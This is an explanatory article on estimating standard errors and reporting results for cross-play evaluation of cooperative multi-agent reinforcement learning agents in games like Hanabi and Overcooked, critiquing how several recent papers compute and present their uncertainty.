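### Two ways to calculate the error

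Forkel and colleagues describe two estimators. The first is the usual one, which they call statistically "not entirely correct". It takes the all-pairs average and, for two players, calculates the error from the spread of the cells:

s² = 1 / (S(S − 1) − 1) × the sum of (J(i, j) − average)² over all i ≠ j

standard error = s / √(S(S − 1))

The average is unbiased, but the standard error is unreliable, because dividing by √(S(S − 1)) is correct only if the cells are independent.

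The second estimator uses disjoint pairs, or disjoint teams in larger games. To get m independent samples of an n-player game, researchers train m × n runs and put each agent in only one team. If XPₖ is the score of team k, averaged over all seatings, then:

average = (1 / m) × the sum of XPₖ

s² = 1 / (m − 1) × the sum of (XPₖ − average)²

standard error = s / √m

Forkel and colleagues use disjoint pairs for the error bands in their graphs but keep the usual estimator in their main Hanabi table. They say they kept it because earlier papers used it and training takes a long time. A five-player PPO run takes more than 100 hours. Five independent teams would need 25 runs, or more than 2,500 hours, whereas the table uses five runs.

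Disjoint pairs also give a poor estimate of the error when there are few of them. The Hanabi graph has four runs for each strength of the entropy bonus, so there are only two disjoint pairs. With two samples, a 95% interval extends almost 13 standard errors on each side of the mean.

The usual estimator fails when there are only as many runs as players. For example, the four-player score of 0.31 for PPO with the weak entropy bonus has a reported error of 0.02, although it comes from a single team. The 0.02 therefore reflects how much the score varies with seating and gives no information about how another four runs would score.

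There is some direct evidence that the errors printed for the two-player results are too small. The two sets of runs of PPO with the weak bonus averaged 15.45 and 22.78. If the first set's printed error of 1.89 were right for both sets, a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

### The variance of an all-pairs average

The all-pairs average is a *U-statistic*, an estimate that averages a function over every possible selection of a fixed number of observations. Here the observations are training runs, and the function is the score of a pair. Hoeffding's 1948 paper *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* studied the variance of U-statistics and showed that their distribution approaches a bell curve as the number of observations grows.

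Rinaldo and Mesner (2016), in *Advanced Statistical Theory*, derive the variance by counting how many members two selections have in common. For cross-play, the calculation needs two quantities:

- V_agent is the variance between agents, after averaging each agent's score over all the partners that the method could produce.
- V_total is the variance between the scores of randomly drawn pairs.

Two pairs without a common agent are independent. Two pairs that share one agent have a covariance of V_agent. Each pair shares an agent with 2(S − 2) other pairs, so the variance of the average over all S(S − 1)/2 pairs is:

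variance = 2 / (S(S − 1)) × [V_total + 2(S − 2) × V_agent]

A pair's score varies partly because of its two agents, which together contribute 2 × V_agent. Let V_pair be the rest, V_total − 2 × V_agent, which depends on how well the particular two agents fit together. The formula then becomes:

variance = 4 × V_agent / S + 2 × V_pair / (S(S − 1))

The pair component shrinks quickly as runs are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of runs. The agent component shrinks only in proportion to the number of runs. (For teams of n players, the 4 in this component becomes n², so a few odd agents do more damage in larger teams.)

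This also gives limits on how far off the usual error is. Suppose both seatings of a pair give the same score. With four runs, the usual estimator is too small by a factor of about 1.5 if all the variation is in the pair component, and about 3.3 if all of it is in the agent component. With twelve runs, the factors are 1.4 and 5.1. These are typical factors, and a single matrix can deviate from them.

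For PPO with the weak bonus, the printed error of 1.89 would rise to between 2.8 and 6.3. If both sets of runs have errors of that size, the 7.3-point difference between them is no longer surprising.

Forkel and colleagues also called their improvement on the two-player Hanabi record, from 24.30 to 24.45, statistically significant. The printed errors are 0.01 for the old record and 0.02 for the new one. If both are too small by a factor of 3.3, the improvement is still about twice its standard error. The improvement is therefore probably real, though the evidence is weaker than the printed errors imply.

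### One odd agent in twelve

Hu and colleagues report 17.65 ± 0.69 for SAD with the side task, the pool with the odd agent that failed with nearly every partner. The usual estimator reproduces the 0.69 error from the odd agent's 22 cells, which are near 0.45, and the other 110, which are near 21.09 and have the small spread that Hu and colleagues report.

Suppose now that each run has a one in twelve chance of producing an odd agent, that any pair with an odd agent scores 0.45, and that every other pair scores 21.09. An ordinary agent can expect 0.45 + 20.64 × 11/12, or 19.37, from a new partner. An odd agent can expect 0.45. This gives:

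V_agent = 1/12 × 11/12 × (19.37 − 0.45)² ≈ 27.3

V_total = (11/12)² × (1 − (11/12)²) × 20.64² ≈ 57.2

V_pair = 57.2 − 2 × 27.3 ≈ 2.5

variance = 4 × 27.3 / 12 + 2 × 2.5 / 132 ≈ 9.15

The standard error is √9.15, or about 3.0, which is more than four times the printed error. Nearly all of it comes from the agent component.

The reason is easier to see by asking what other pools of twelve would have scored under the same assumptions.

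| Odd agents among the twelve | Chance | All-pairs average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 21.1 |
| 1 | 38% | 17.7 |
| 2 | 19% | 14.5 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 11.7 or less |

A standard error of 0.69 gives a 95% interval from 16.3 to 19.0. Only pools with exactly one odd agent would score in this range, so about 62% of repeated experiments would score outside it.

The standard error of 3.0 depends on the true rate of odd agents, which is uncertain. With twelve runs, the standard error would be 1.6 if one agent in fifty were odd and 3.8 if one in five were.

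The gain of 4.42 points from adding Other-Play is more than six times its standard error if we use the printed errors. If the error for the version without Other-Play is 3.0 instead, the gain is only about one and a half times its standard error, and chance could easily explain most of it.

### Average all pairs, but calculate the error by agent

Since disjoint pairs give an honest error, it may seem best to use them for the average too. But this throws away information. Rinaldo and Mesner show that an average over all selections is always at least as precise as an average over disjoint blocks of the same observations. For two-player cross-play with an even number of runs:

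variance with disjoint pairs = 4 × V_agent / S + 2 × V_pair / S

With disjoint pairs, the agent component is the same as in the all-pairs formula, but the pair component is S − 1 times as large. V_pair is so small in the SAD example that the standard error would rise only from 3.03 with all 66 pairs to 3.09 with six disjoint pairs.

In the lever game, averaging over all pairs gives a much more precise estimate than averaging over disjoint pairs. A self-play agent has a one in nine chance of matching a new partner whichever good lever it pulls, so V_agent is zero and all the variation is in the pair component. With ten runs, the standard error is 0.047 for the average over all 45 pairs and 0.14 for the average over five disjoint pairs. Researchers would need 90 runs to get a standard error of 0.047 from disjoint pairs.

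The average should use every pair, but its error bar should be calculated with the agent as the unit that varies.

One way to do this is to leave out one agent at a time, which statisticians call a *jackknife*. For each agent, the researchers remove its row and column and recalculate the all-pairs average. If removing different agents changes the average a lot, the result depends heavily on which agents happened to be in the pool. Lin, Lunde and Sarkar (2020), in *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife*, give the variance as:

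variance = the sum over all agents i of (average without i − mean of these averages)²

The calculation needs no new games, and for pairs it needs only each agent's average with the others. If rᵢ is this average for agent i and U is the all-pairs average, it reduces to:

standard error = 2 / (S − 2) × √( the sum of (rᵢ − U)² )

For SAD with the side task, removing the odd agent raises the average from 17.65 to 21.09. If the other eleven agents are alike, removing any one of them lowers the average to about 17.34. The resulting standard error is about 3.6. Differences among the eleven would make it larger, so 3.6 is the smallest standard error consistent with the published averages.

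This is higher than the 3.0 from the formula, partly because the jackknife estimates the error for a pool with one agent fewer. Lin and colleagues prove that on average it either overstates the variance or gets it right. Their proof covers networks in which a link is either present or absent, but it should carry over to tables of scores because each score also depends on two independently drawn members. In the lever game with ten runs, the jackknife would give an error of about 0.07 instead of 0.047. That is cautious, but still only half the error with disjoint pairs.

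Another way is to resample whole agents, known as the *vertex bootstrap*:

1. Draw S agents at random from the pool, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Look up the scores of all pairs among the drawn agents in the original matrix.
3. Leave out any pair that consists of two copies of the same agent.
4. Average the remaining scores.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and use the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error.

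Step 3 is easy to overlook. Two copies of the same agent form a self-pair, and on average 1/S of the drawn pairs are self-pairs. In the SAD example, counting their self-play scores would raise the resampled averages by about half a point.

The procedure comes from the study of social networks, where researchers fill these gaps differently. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) explains that the original version replaces each self-comparison with a randomly chosen comparison from the data, but the paper itself uses the overall average. For cross-play, either is acceptable as long as the replacement comes from outside the diagonal. *Snowboot* (2019), which describes software for the procedure, notes that the method is popular in the social sciences but little known among statisticians.

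Resampling cells instead of agents would not help, because it would again treat the cells as independent.

Aronow and colleagues offer a third method, which works directly with the differences between pairs' scores and the average. For a simple average over P pairs, it is:

variance = 1 / P² × the sum of e_d × e_d′

Here e_d is the score of pair d minus the overall average. The sum covers each pair with itself and with every other pair that shares one of its agents. If an unusual agent lowers the scores of eleven pairs, the products of their e_d values are all large and positive, which increases the error. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) describes this as a set of overlapping clusters, one for each member, and credits the estimator to Fafchamps and Gubert (2007).

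The methods give these results for SAD with the side task. All except the printed error assume that the other eleven agents are alike.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Cells as separate samples (printed) | 0.69 |
| Variance formula, one odd agent in twelve | 3.0 |
| Products of differences, Aronow and colleagues | 2.8 |
| Leaving out one agent at a time | 3.6 |
| Resampling agents | 3.1 |

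The four methods that allow for shared agents give errors within a point of each other, all at least four times the printed error. Resampling also gives a more believable interval, from about 11.8 to 21.1. The interval extends further below 17.65 than above it, as it should when the main uncertainty is how many odd agents a pool contains.

None of these methods is fully reliable with so few agents. In simulations, Aronow and colleagues found their estimator reliable with about 50 to 100 members, far more than most cross-play pools contain. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* reports that resampling overstates the variance in small samples. Zu and Qin (2025), in *Local bootstrap for network data*, say that methods of this kind often perform poorly with small or moderate samples. They propose resampling each member together with its neighbours instead.

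A more basic problem is that a small pool can miss rare agents entirely. If one run in twelve produces an odd agent, 35% of pools of twelve contain none. All these methods would then give an error near zero, because they can only use the variation in the matrix. A different problem arises when the agent component is zero, as in the lever game. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U-statistic* entry, the distribution of such averages need not approach a bell curve, so an interval of two standard errors may not cover 95% of cases.

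### Three weak runs of eight

Wolski and colleagues give another reason not to average over all pairs. In one Yokai implementation, three of the eight runs were weak. They argue that if every agent plays with every other, these three "would participate in a disproportionate number of pairings" and could make the whole implementation look bad. They therefore used disjoint pairs to estimate their errors.

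Counting the pairs shows that the average has no such distortion. Of the 28 pairs, 18 (64%) contain a weak agent.

With disjoint pairs, the eight agents form four pairs. There are two possibilities:

| How the weak agents fall | Chance | Pairs with a weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| All three in different pairs | 4/7 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Two together, one with a sound agent | 3/7 | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The expected share is 4/7 × 75% + 3/7 × 50%, again 64%. Each weak agent also plays in a quarter of the pairs under both schemes, 7 of 28 in one and 1 of 4 in the other.

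Suppose pairs of sound agents score 6 and all other pairs score 3. The average over all pairs is 4.07. Disjoint pairs would give either 3.75 or 4.5, depending on the draw, and the average over all possible draws is also 4.07. Disjoint pairing therefore adds some random variation without changing the expected score.

The objection is right about the error bar. The eighteen low scores all come from three weak runs, so they are weaker evidence that the implementation often fails than eighteen independent scores would be. With three weak runs in eight, the 95% interval for the true rate of weak runs is about 9% to 76%. Leaving out or resampling agents would show this uncertainty, most of which would be hidden by an error calculated as if the 28 pairs were independent.

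When the same agents take part in several comparisons, the results may not be independent, even if no agent appears twice within a comparison. For pairs from different implementations, Wolski and colleagues let each agent play with one partner from every other implementation. With 88 agents from 11 implementations, this gives 440 pairings, with each agent in ten of them. Their 95% interval for these pairings is about a third as wide as the interval for pairs from the same implementation, which apparently rests on 44 pairings. One would expect roughly this ratio if they treated all 440 pairings as independent.

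If most of the variation comes from individual agents, the narrower interval should be about three times as wide, roughly ±0.3 instead of ±0.09. This hardly changes the conclusion, since the interval for pairs from the same implementation was already ±0.28. Differences of a few tenths of a point remain possible.

### More games cannot replace more runs

Lucas and Allen report a standard error of 0.01 for every method's inter-seed score in their Hanabi study. They attribute their lower errors than earlier work to the large number of games. These errors measure how much the scores would change if the same 128 agents played again with newly shuffled decks, which is not the uncertainty needed to compare methods.

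To include the luck of individual games, the variance formula needs a third component. If V_game is the variance of a single game's score and each cell averages G games, then:

variance = 4 × V_agent / S + 2 × V_pair / (S(S − 1)) + V_game / (S(S − 1) × G)

Only the last component shrinks when the same agents play more games. The next table applies the formula to the SAD example, assuming that single-game scores have a standard deviation of 5 points.

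| Training runs | Games per cell | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 132 | 3.06 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 1,320,000 | 3.03 |
| 24 | 1 | 552 | 2.15 |
| 230 | 1 | 52,670 | 0.69 |

With twelve runs, going from one game per cell to 10,000 reduces the error by only 0.03 points. Doubling the number of runs reduces it by almost a point, even with one game per cell. It would take about 230 runs to reach the precision that Hu and colleagues reported for twelve runs.

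Aronow and colleagues give similar advice for studies that observe the same pairs of countries year after year, where the number of countries matters more than the number of years.

Errors based on games also hide how much more one method's score varies between training runs than another's. Lucas and Allen report 17.7 ± 0.01 for SAD with the side task and 24.2 ± 0.01 for off-belief learning. The SAD pool includes the agent that failed with nearly every partner, so another pool trained the same way could easily score several points higher or lower. The five off-belief learning agents cooperate with each other as well as with themselves, so their average probably depends much less on which runs are included.

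Playing many games per cell is still worthwhile, because one game isn't enough to tell which agent is the odd one out. But once the luck of the cards adds only a few hundredths of a point of error, any remaining computing time is better used to train new agents.

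## What to report and how to make a comparison fair

Suppose method A produces six agents, three that follow one convention and three that follow another. Two of these agents score 24 together if they share a convention and 3 if they don't. Every pair of agents from method B scores 18, and so does each of B's agents when paired with a copy of itself.

| Summary | A | B | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
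| Mean over all pairs | 11.4 | 18 | What to expect, on average, from two new runs |
| Median pair | 3 | 18 | The score that at least half of the pairs reach |
| Worst pair | 3 | 18 | How badly two of the tested agents can do together |
| Best pair | 24 | 18 | What somebody can get by choosing both agents |
| Mean with self-pairs | 13.5 | 18 | What to expect if partners are always copies of these six agents |
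| Mean without one agent | 11.4 | 18 | Whether the result depends on a single agent |

A is ahead only when the comparison uses each method's best pair. The mean is the right summary for someone who will train one agent and pair it with the one a stranger has trained. A's mean is 11.4, although none of its pairs scores close to that, since six score 24 and the other nine score 3.

The median is closer to what most of A's pairs score, but it is unstable. If each run is equally likely to end up with either convention, at least five of the six runs will agree in 22% of experiments. At least ten of the 15 pairs then score 24, so the median rises from 3 to 24 and A appears to beat B. The mean would put A ahead only if all six runs agreed, which happens in 3% of experiments.

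With equal odds, the true expected score of two new runs is 13.5. The mean with self-pairs matches it here by coincidence. An even split gives the lowest mean over different agents that six runs of A can have, and including the self-pairs raises it to 13.5. Over many experiments, the mean over different agents would average 13.5, and the mean with self-pairs would average 15.25.

Leaving out an agent doesn't change A's mean, because each agent averages 11.4 with the other five. A result can therefore pass this check even when most pairs fail.

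### Two pools with the same fifteen scores

Suppose a method C also produces six agents. Four of them share a convention and score 24 with each other, while the other two score 3 with everyone, including each other. The four agents form six pairs, so C has six pairs at 24 and nine at 3, just like A. The two methods therefore have the same histogram of scores and the same mean, median, best score and worst score.

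The two methods have different problems. C usually finds the same convention but sometimes goes wrong. If that holds for other developers' runs too, a developer could train several agents, keep one from the largest compatible group and expect it to work with most agents that others chose the same way. With A, the largest group in one developer's batch has about an even chance of differing from the largest group in another's. Readers need the full matrix, with the agents named, to tell which case applies.

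Large matrices are easier to read with compatible agents next to each other. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measure how similar two agents are by comparing cross-play with self-play:

similarity(a, b) = [ J(a, b) + J(b, a) ] / [ J(a, a) + J(b, b) ]

If A's agents score 24 with their own copies, two of them with the same convention have a similarity of 48/48, or 1, and two with different conventions have 6/48, or about 0.13. Ni and colleagues give these similarities to a clustering algorithm that also chooses the number of groups. In one Overcooked kitchen, it divided ten agents into three groups. They train a specialised teammate for each group, but the same method could order the rows of a published matrix. The method works badly for agents with self-play scores near or below zero, because the ratio then means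 little.

### A protocol

1. Name the partners that the score should describe, such as other runs of the same method, agents from a list of other methods, or people who know certain conventions. Otherwise it is easy to test with whatever agents are at hand and then draw conclusions about people.

2. Before training, write down the pool, the pairings, the grounds for excluding a run and the number of runs. A researcher who checks A's mean after every new run, and stops as soon as it beats B's 18, will succeed half the time, because the first two runs agree half the time. With six runs fixed in advance, A beats B in one experiment in 32.

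3. Tune on one set of runs and report on fresh ones, with the same tuning budget for every method. If the tuning runs also supply the final score, the luck that made a setting look good stays in the result.

4. Use equal numbers of runs wherever a maximum or minimum appears. The best pair tends to improve with more runs and the worst pair tends to get worse. With two runs of A, the "worst" pair scores 24 half the time; with six runs, it does so 3% of the time, so more thorough testing makes the method look less safe. If one pool is larger, researchers can draw many random subsets the size of the smaller pool and average their best or worst scores. Averages over all pairs don't need equal numbers.

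5. Average all pairs of different agents, in both seatings. This leaves no room to choose favourable pairs, and it uses more of the information than disjoint pairs do.

6. Calculate the error by agent, and state what the number after "±" means. Resampling whole agents is the safest default. For A's mean, it gives a standard error of about 3.3, compared with a true value of 2.7 if the conventions are equally likely. The usual formula, which treats cells as independent, gives 1.9. Leaving out one agent at a time gives exactly zero, because A's mean never changes.

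7. Publish the matrix and list every excluded run with the reason. If there were none, say so. Readers can then calculate whichever summary they need and judge the exclusions for themselves.

The second step should also cover the levels of the game. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues reanalysed published results for four algorithms on 14 maps from a StarCraft benchmark. Over all 14 maps, the algorithm QMIX beat an older one, VDN. They then picked a seemingly balanced set of six maps, with two easy, two medium and two hard. On those six, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN needed less training. Gorsane and colleagues want benchmark designers to fix a compulsory set of levels, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results.

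### What the runs cost

Most of this protocol takes almost no time compared with training the agents. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairings, and at the speed that Forkel and colleagues report for Hanabi, playing 5,000 games with each pairing would take less than half a minute in total. Training the ten agents would take more than 400 hours with PPO, or more than 2,400 hours with two-player off-belief learning taken to level 6.

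Doing fresh runs after tuning and having enough runs overall both take a lot of compute. Researchers with a fixed number of runs can change how they divide them between tuning and the final score. Forkel and colleagues used 44 runs to choose the entropy bonus and measure the result. They could have tried each of the ten strengths twice and kept 24 runs for the final score, but the choice of strength would have been less reliable because each strength would have had only one pair of agents.

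Whether that would be a good trade depends on how much the pairs vary. Pairs trained with the stronger bonus barely differ, so twenty more runs would hardly change the result. With the weak bonus, two sets of four runs differed by more than seven points, so extra runs would be valuable there. Comparing averages doesn't require equal numbers of runs, so it makes sense to give more of the runs to the method with the less predictable results.

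A team may be able to do only four runs. The full matrix then has only 16 cells, so there is good reason to print all of it. With so few runs, the team should also be careful about calling a method reliable. If one run in twelve produces an odd agent, a pool of four has a 71% chance of containing none, and even a pool of ten has a 42% chance.

In other settings, computing time is a weaker excuse for reporting few runs. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, needed about two and a half hours per run in Overcooked, so ten runs in each of five kitchens took around 120 hours. Chirra and colleagues limited each program to two hours, so doubling their runs from six to twelve would have added at most twelve hours for each model in each version of a game.

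### How recent papers report cross-play

The table below includes work by Kang and colleagues, who train an agent with partners that are penalized for entering certain game states and so learn unusual ways to do the task. It also includes *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025), which chooses combinations of kitchen and partner for training based on how badly the agent does in them.

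| Paper | Runs per method | Pairs behind the score | Left out | Error shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forkel and colleagues | 4 (5 for five players) | All pairs or teams of different runs | Self-pairs | Standard error, cells treated as independent |
| Chirra and colleagues | 6 (baselines 4, 10 or 12) | All 30 ordered pairings | Self-pairs | Standard deviation in OvercookedV2, standard error in Yokai and Hanabi |
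| Hui and colleagues | 5 (4 for five players) | Same-method pairs, plus 40 outside partners | Self-pairs | Standard error |
| Kang and colleagues | 10 | All pairs of different runs | Self-pairs, and one baseline in some tests | Standard deviation across runs |
| You and colleagues | 3 | Pairs within and between methods | None stated | Standard error over 100 test runs, for play with a simulated person |
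| Ni and colleagues | 10 partners for training, 10 for testing | The agent with each test partner | Training partners | 95% interval over evaluation seeds |

All six papers average over pairs or partners instead of reporting the best pair. None mentions a discarded training run in its main text. It may be that no runs were discarded, but a reader can't be sure unless the paper states this.

The number after "±" is harder to interpret because it can be a standard deviation or a standard error. Chirra and colleagues' OvercookedV2 table lists self-play training at 36 ± 82 in one kitchen, where 82 is a standard deviation, but their Yokai table has entries such as 7.3 ± 0.2, where 0.2 is a standard error. If the 82 describes the spread over the 90 ordered pairings of ten agents, the usual formula gives a standard error of 8.6, which is probably too small.

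Kang and colleagues report standard deviations throughout. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, their method scores 168 ± 32 in cross-play and the best baseline, Fictitious Co-Play, scores 107 ± 17. If these are the standard deviations of the ten agents' averages with their partners, leaving out one agent at a time gives standard errors of about 24 and 13, and the lead of 61 points is about 2.2 times its standard error. Dividing the standard deviations by √10 would make the lead more than five times its standard error, but this treats the agents' averages as independent, when they also depend on the partners' quality. The new method is probably better in this kitchen, though by an uncertain amount. Its lead in the Coordination Ring kitchen, where it scores 316 and the best baseline 175, is much more secure.

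The last row of the table has the same weakness as the errors of 0.01 that Lucas and Allen reported, because an interval over evaluation seeds reflects variation between games, not between training runs. A standard error over 100 test runs of three trained agents probably has this weakness too.

Papers can also exclude whole kitchens or settings. Kang and colleagues leave one of their five kitchens out of the main table, explaining that most methods score highly there. The full results in their appendix include this kitchen, and it is the only one where their method doesn't have the highest average, scoring 493 against 499 for ordinary PPO. This tiny difference hardly affects the overall comparison, but readers who see only the main table would think the new method came first in every kitchen.

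Hui and colleagues trained an agent with a simulated population of partners and tried four population sizes in five-player Hanabi. Their table of best results lists 11.07 for play with the same method and 11.39 for play with outside partners. The first score comes from a population of five and the second from a population of eight, so no single version of the method achieved both. The version with eight scored 10.61 with its own method. The difference between 10.61 and 11.07 is within the printed errors, so combining scores from two versions makes little difference here.

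The choice of baseline affects the comparison more. In the same table, a competing method called MEP scores 5.13 in its original design, because memory limits restricted it to a population of one. In Hui and colleagues' memory-saving design, MEP reached 10.98 at its best population size. The advantage of nearly six points therefore comes from the memory-saving design, and there is no clear evidence that the new training objective improves this score.

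Many papers reuse agents that others have published. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, trained three runs of an agent that reads the game state as text, and paired them with published Other-Play and off-belief learning agents. Reusing agents saves a lot of time and means everyone tests with the same partners, but it also means accepting how many runs someone else trained and which ones they selected. Three agents form only three pairs, so one unusual agent affects two of them. Sudhakar and colleagues were surprised by how poorly the Other-Play agents did with each other, and they suspect that some of those runs failed to learn the game's symmetries. They published the results of every pairing, so readers can look for the agents responsible.

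Tests with people have improved. In the 2020 Hanabi trial, Hu and colleagues used one agent per method. Kang and colleagues had 40 people play Overcooked with agents from five runs of each method, so their result depends much less on the choice of a single agent.

### The 2022 protocol

Gorsane and colleagues also reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. They proposed a standard protocol with ten training runs per method, 95% intervals, and public code and raw results.

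Only two of the six papers in the table have pools of ten. One gives 95% intervals, and those cover evaluation seeds. It is more common to print scores for individual pairs, which Forkel and colleagues, Hui and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues all do for at least some of their experiments.

The protocol treats each training run as one team with one score, so parts of it need changing for cross-play. For example, it takes the best joint policy found during training and tests it on 320 games. Using this many games reduces the effect of luck on the final test. But choosing the policy by its self-play score may favour private conventions, so the last checkpoint is a safer choice for cross-play.

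The protocol also summarises results with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores, as Wang and colleagues do. In cross-play, this can hide the failures that the test is meant to detect. An interquartile mean over pairs leaves out the lowest 25% of scores, and one odd agent among twelve plays in only 11 of the 66 pairs (17%), so all of its failures would be left out. For the SAD agents with the side task, the result would be about 21.1 instead of 17.65, the same as if Hu and colleagues had dropped the odd agent without reporting it.

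### Dividing by the highest score

Researchers often rescale scores before averaging over several levels, because a kitchen where good teams earn 500 points would otherwise count for more than one where they earn 100. You and colleagues do this for their cross-play results in five kitchens. In each kitchen, the highest reward becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. The 2022 protocol uses a similar formula:

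normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

However, a method's result then depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose methods X and Y have the following scores in two kitchens, and a failing baseline scores 0 in both. Later, someone adds method W.

| Method | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | Normalised average without W | Normalised average with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
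| X | 100 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Y | 80 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| W | 200 | 30 | – | 0.75 |

Adding W reverses the ranking of X and Y, although neither played differently. W raises the maximum in the first kitchen, so X's lead there counts for less.

If the highest score comes from a single pair, the normalized score also depends on the luck of selection. With A's best pair at 24 and its worst at 3, B's 18 becomes (18 − 3) / (24 − 3), or 0.71. If all of A's agents had followed different conventions, every pair of them would have scored 3, and B's 18, as the highest score, would have become 1. B therefore looks worse because some of A's runs happened to agree, which is more likely the more runs A has.

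Setting the lowest score to 0 can also exaggerate small differences. Comparing only PPO and the new method in the kitchen that Kang and colleagues left out of their main table would turn scores of 499 and 493 into 1 and 0.

A fixed reference avoids these problems. In Hanabi, it can be the maximum score of 25 points. Kang and colleagues divide their scores with human partners by the average self-play score of PPO in each kitchen. Adding another method doesn't change that number, and other researchers can estimate it by training PPO. Some normalised scores may exceed 1, which does no harm. The raw scores should appear as well, since a normalised score of 1 could mean twenty soups or one.
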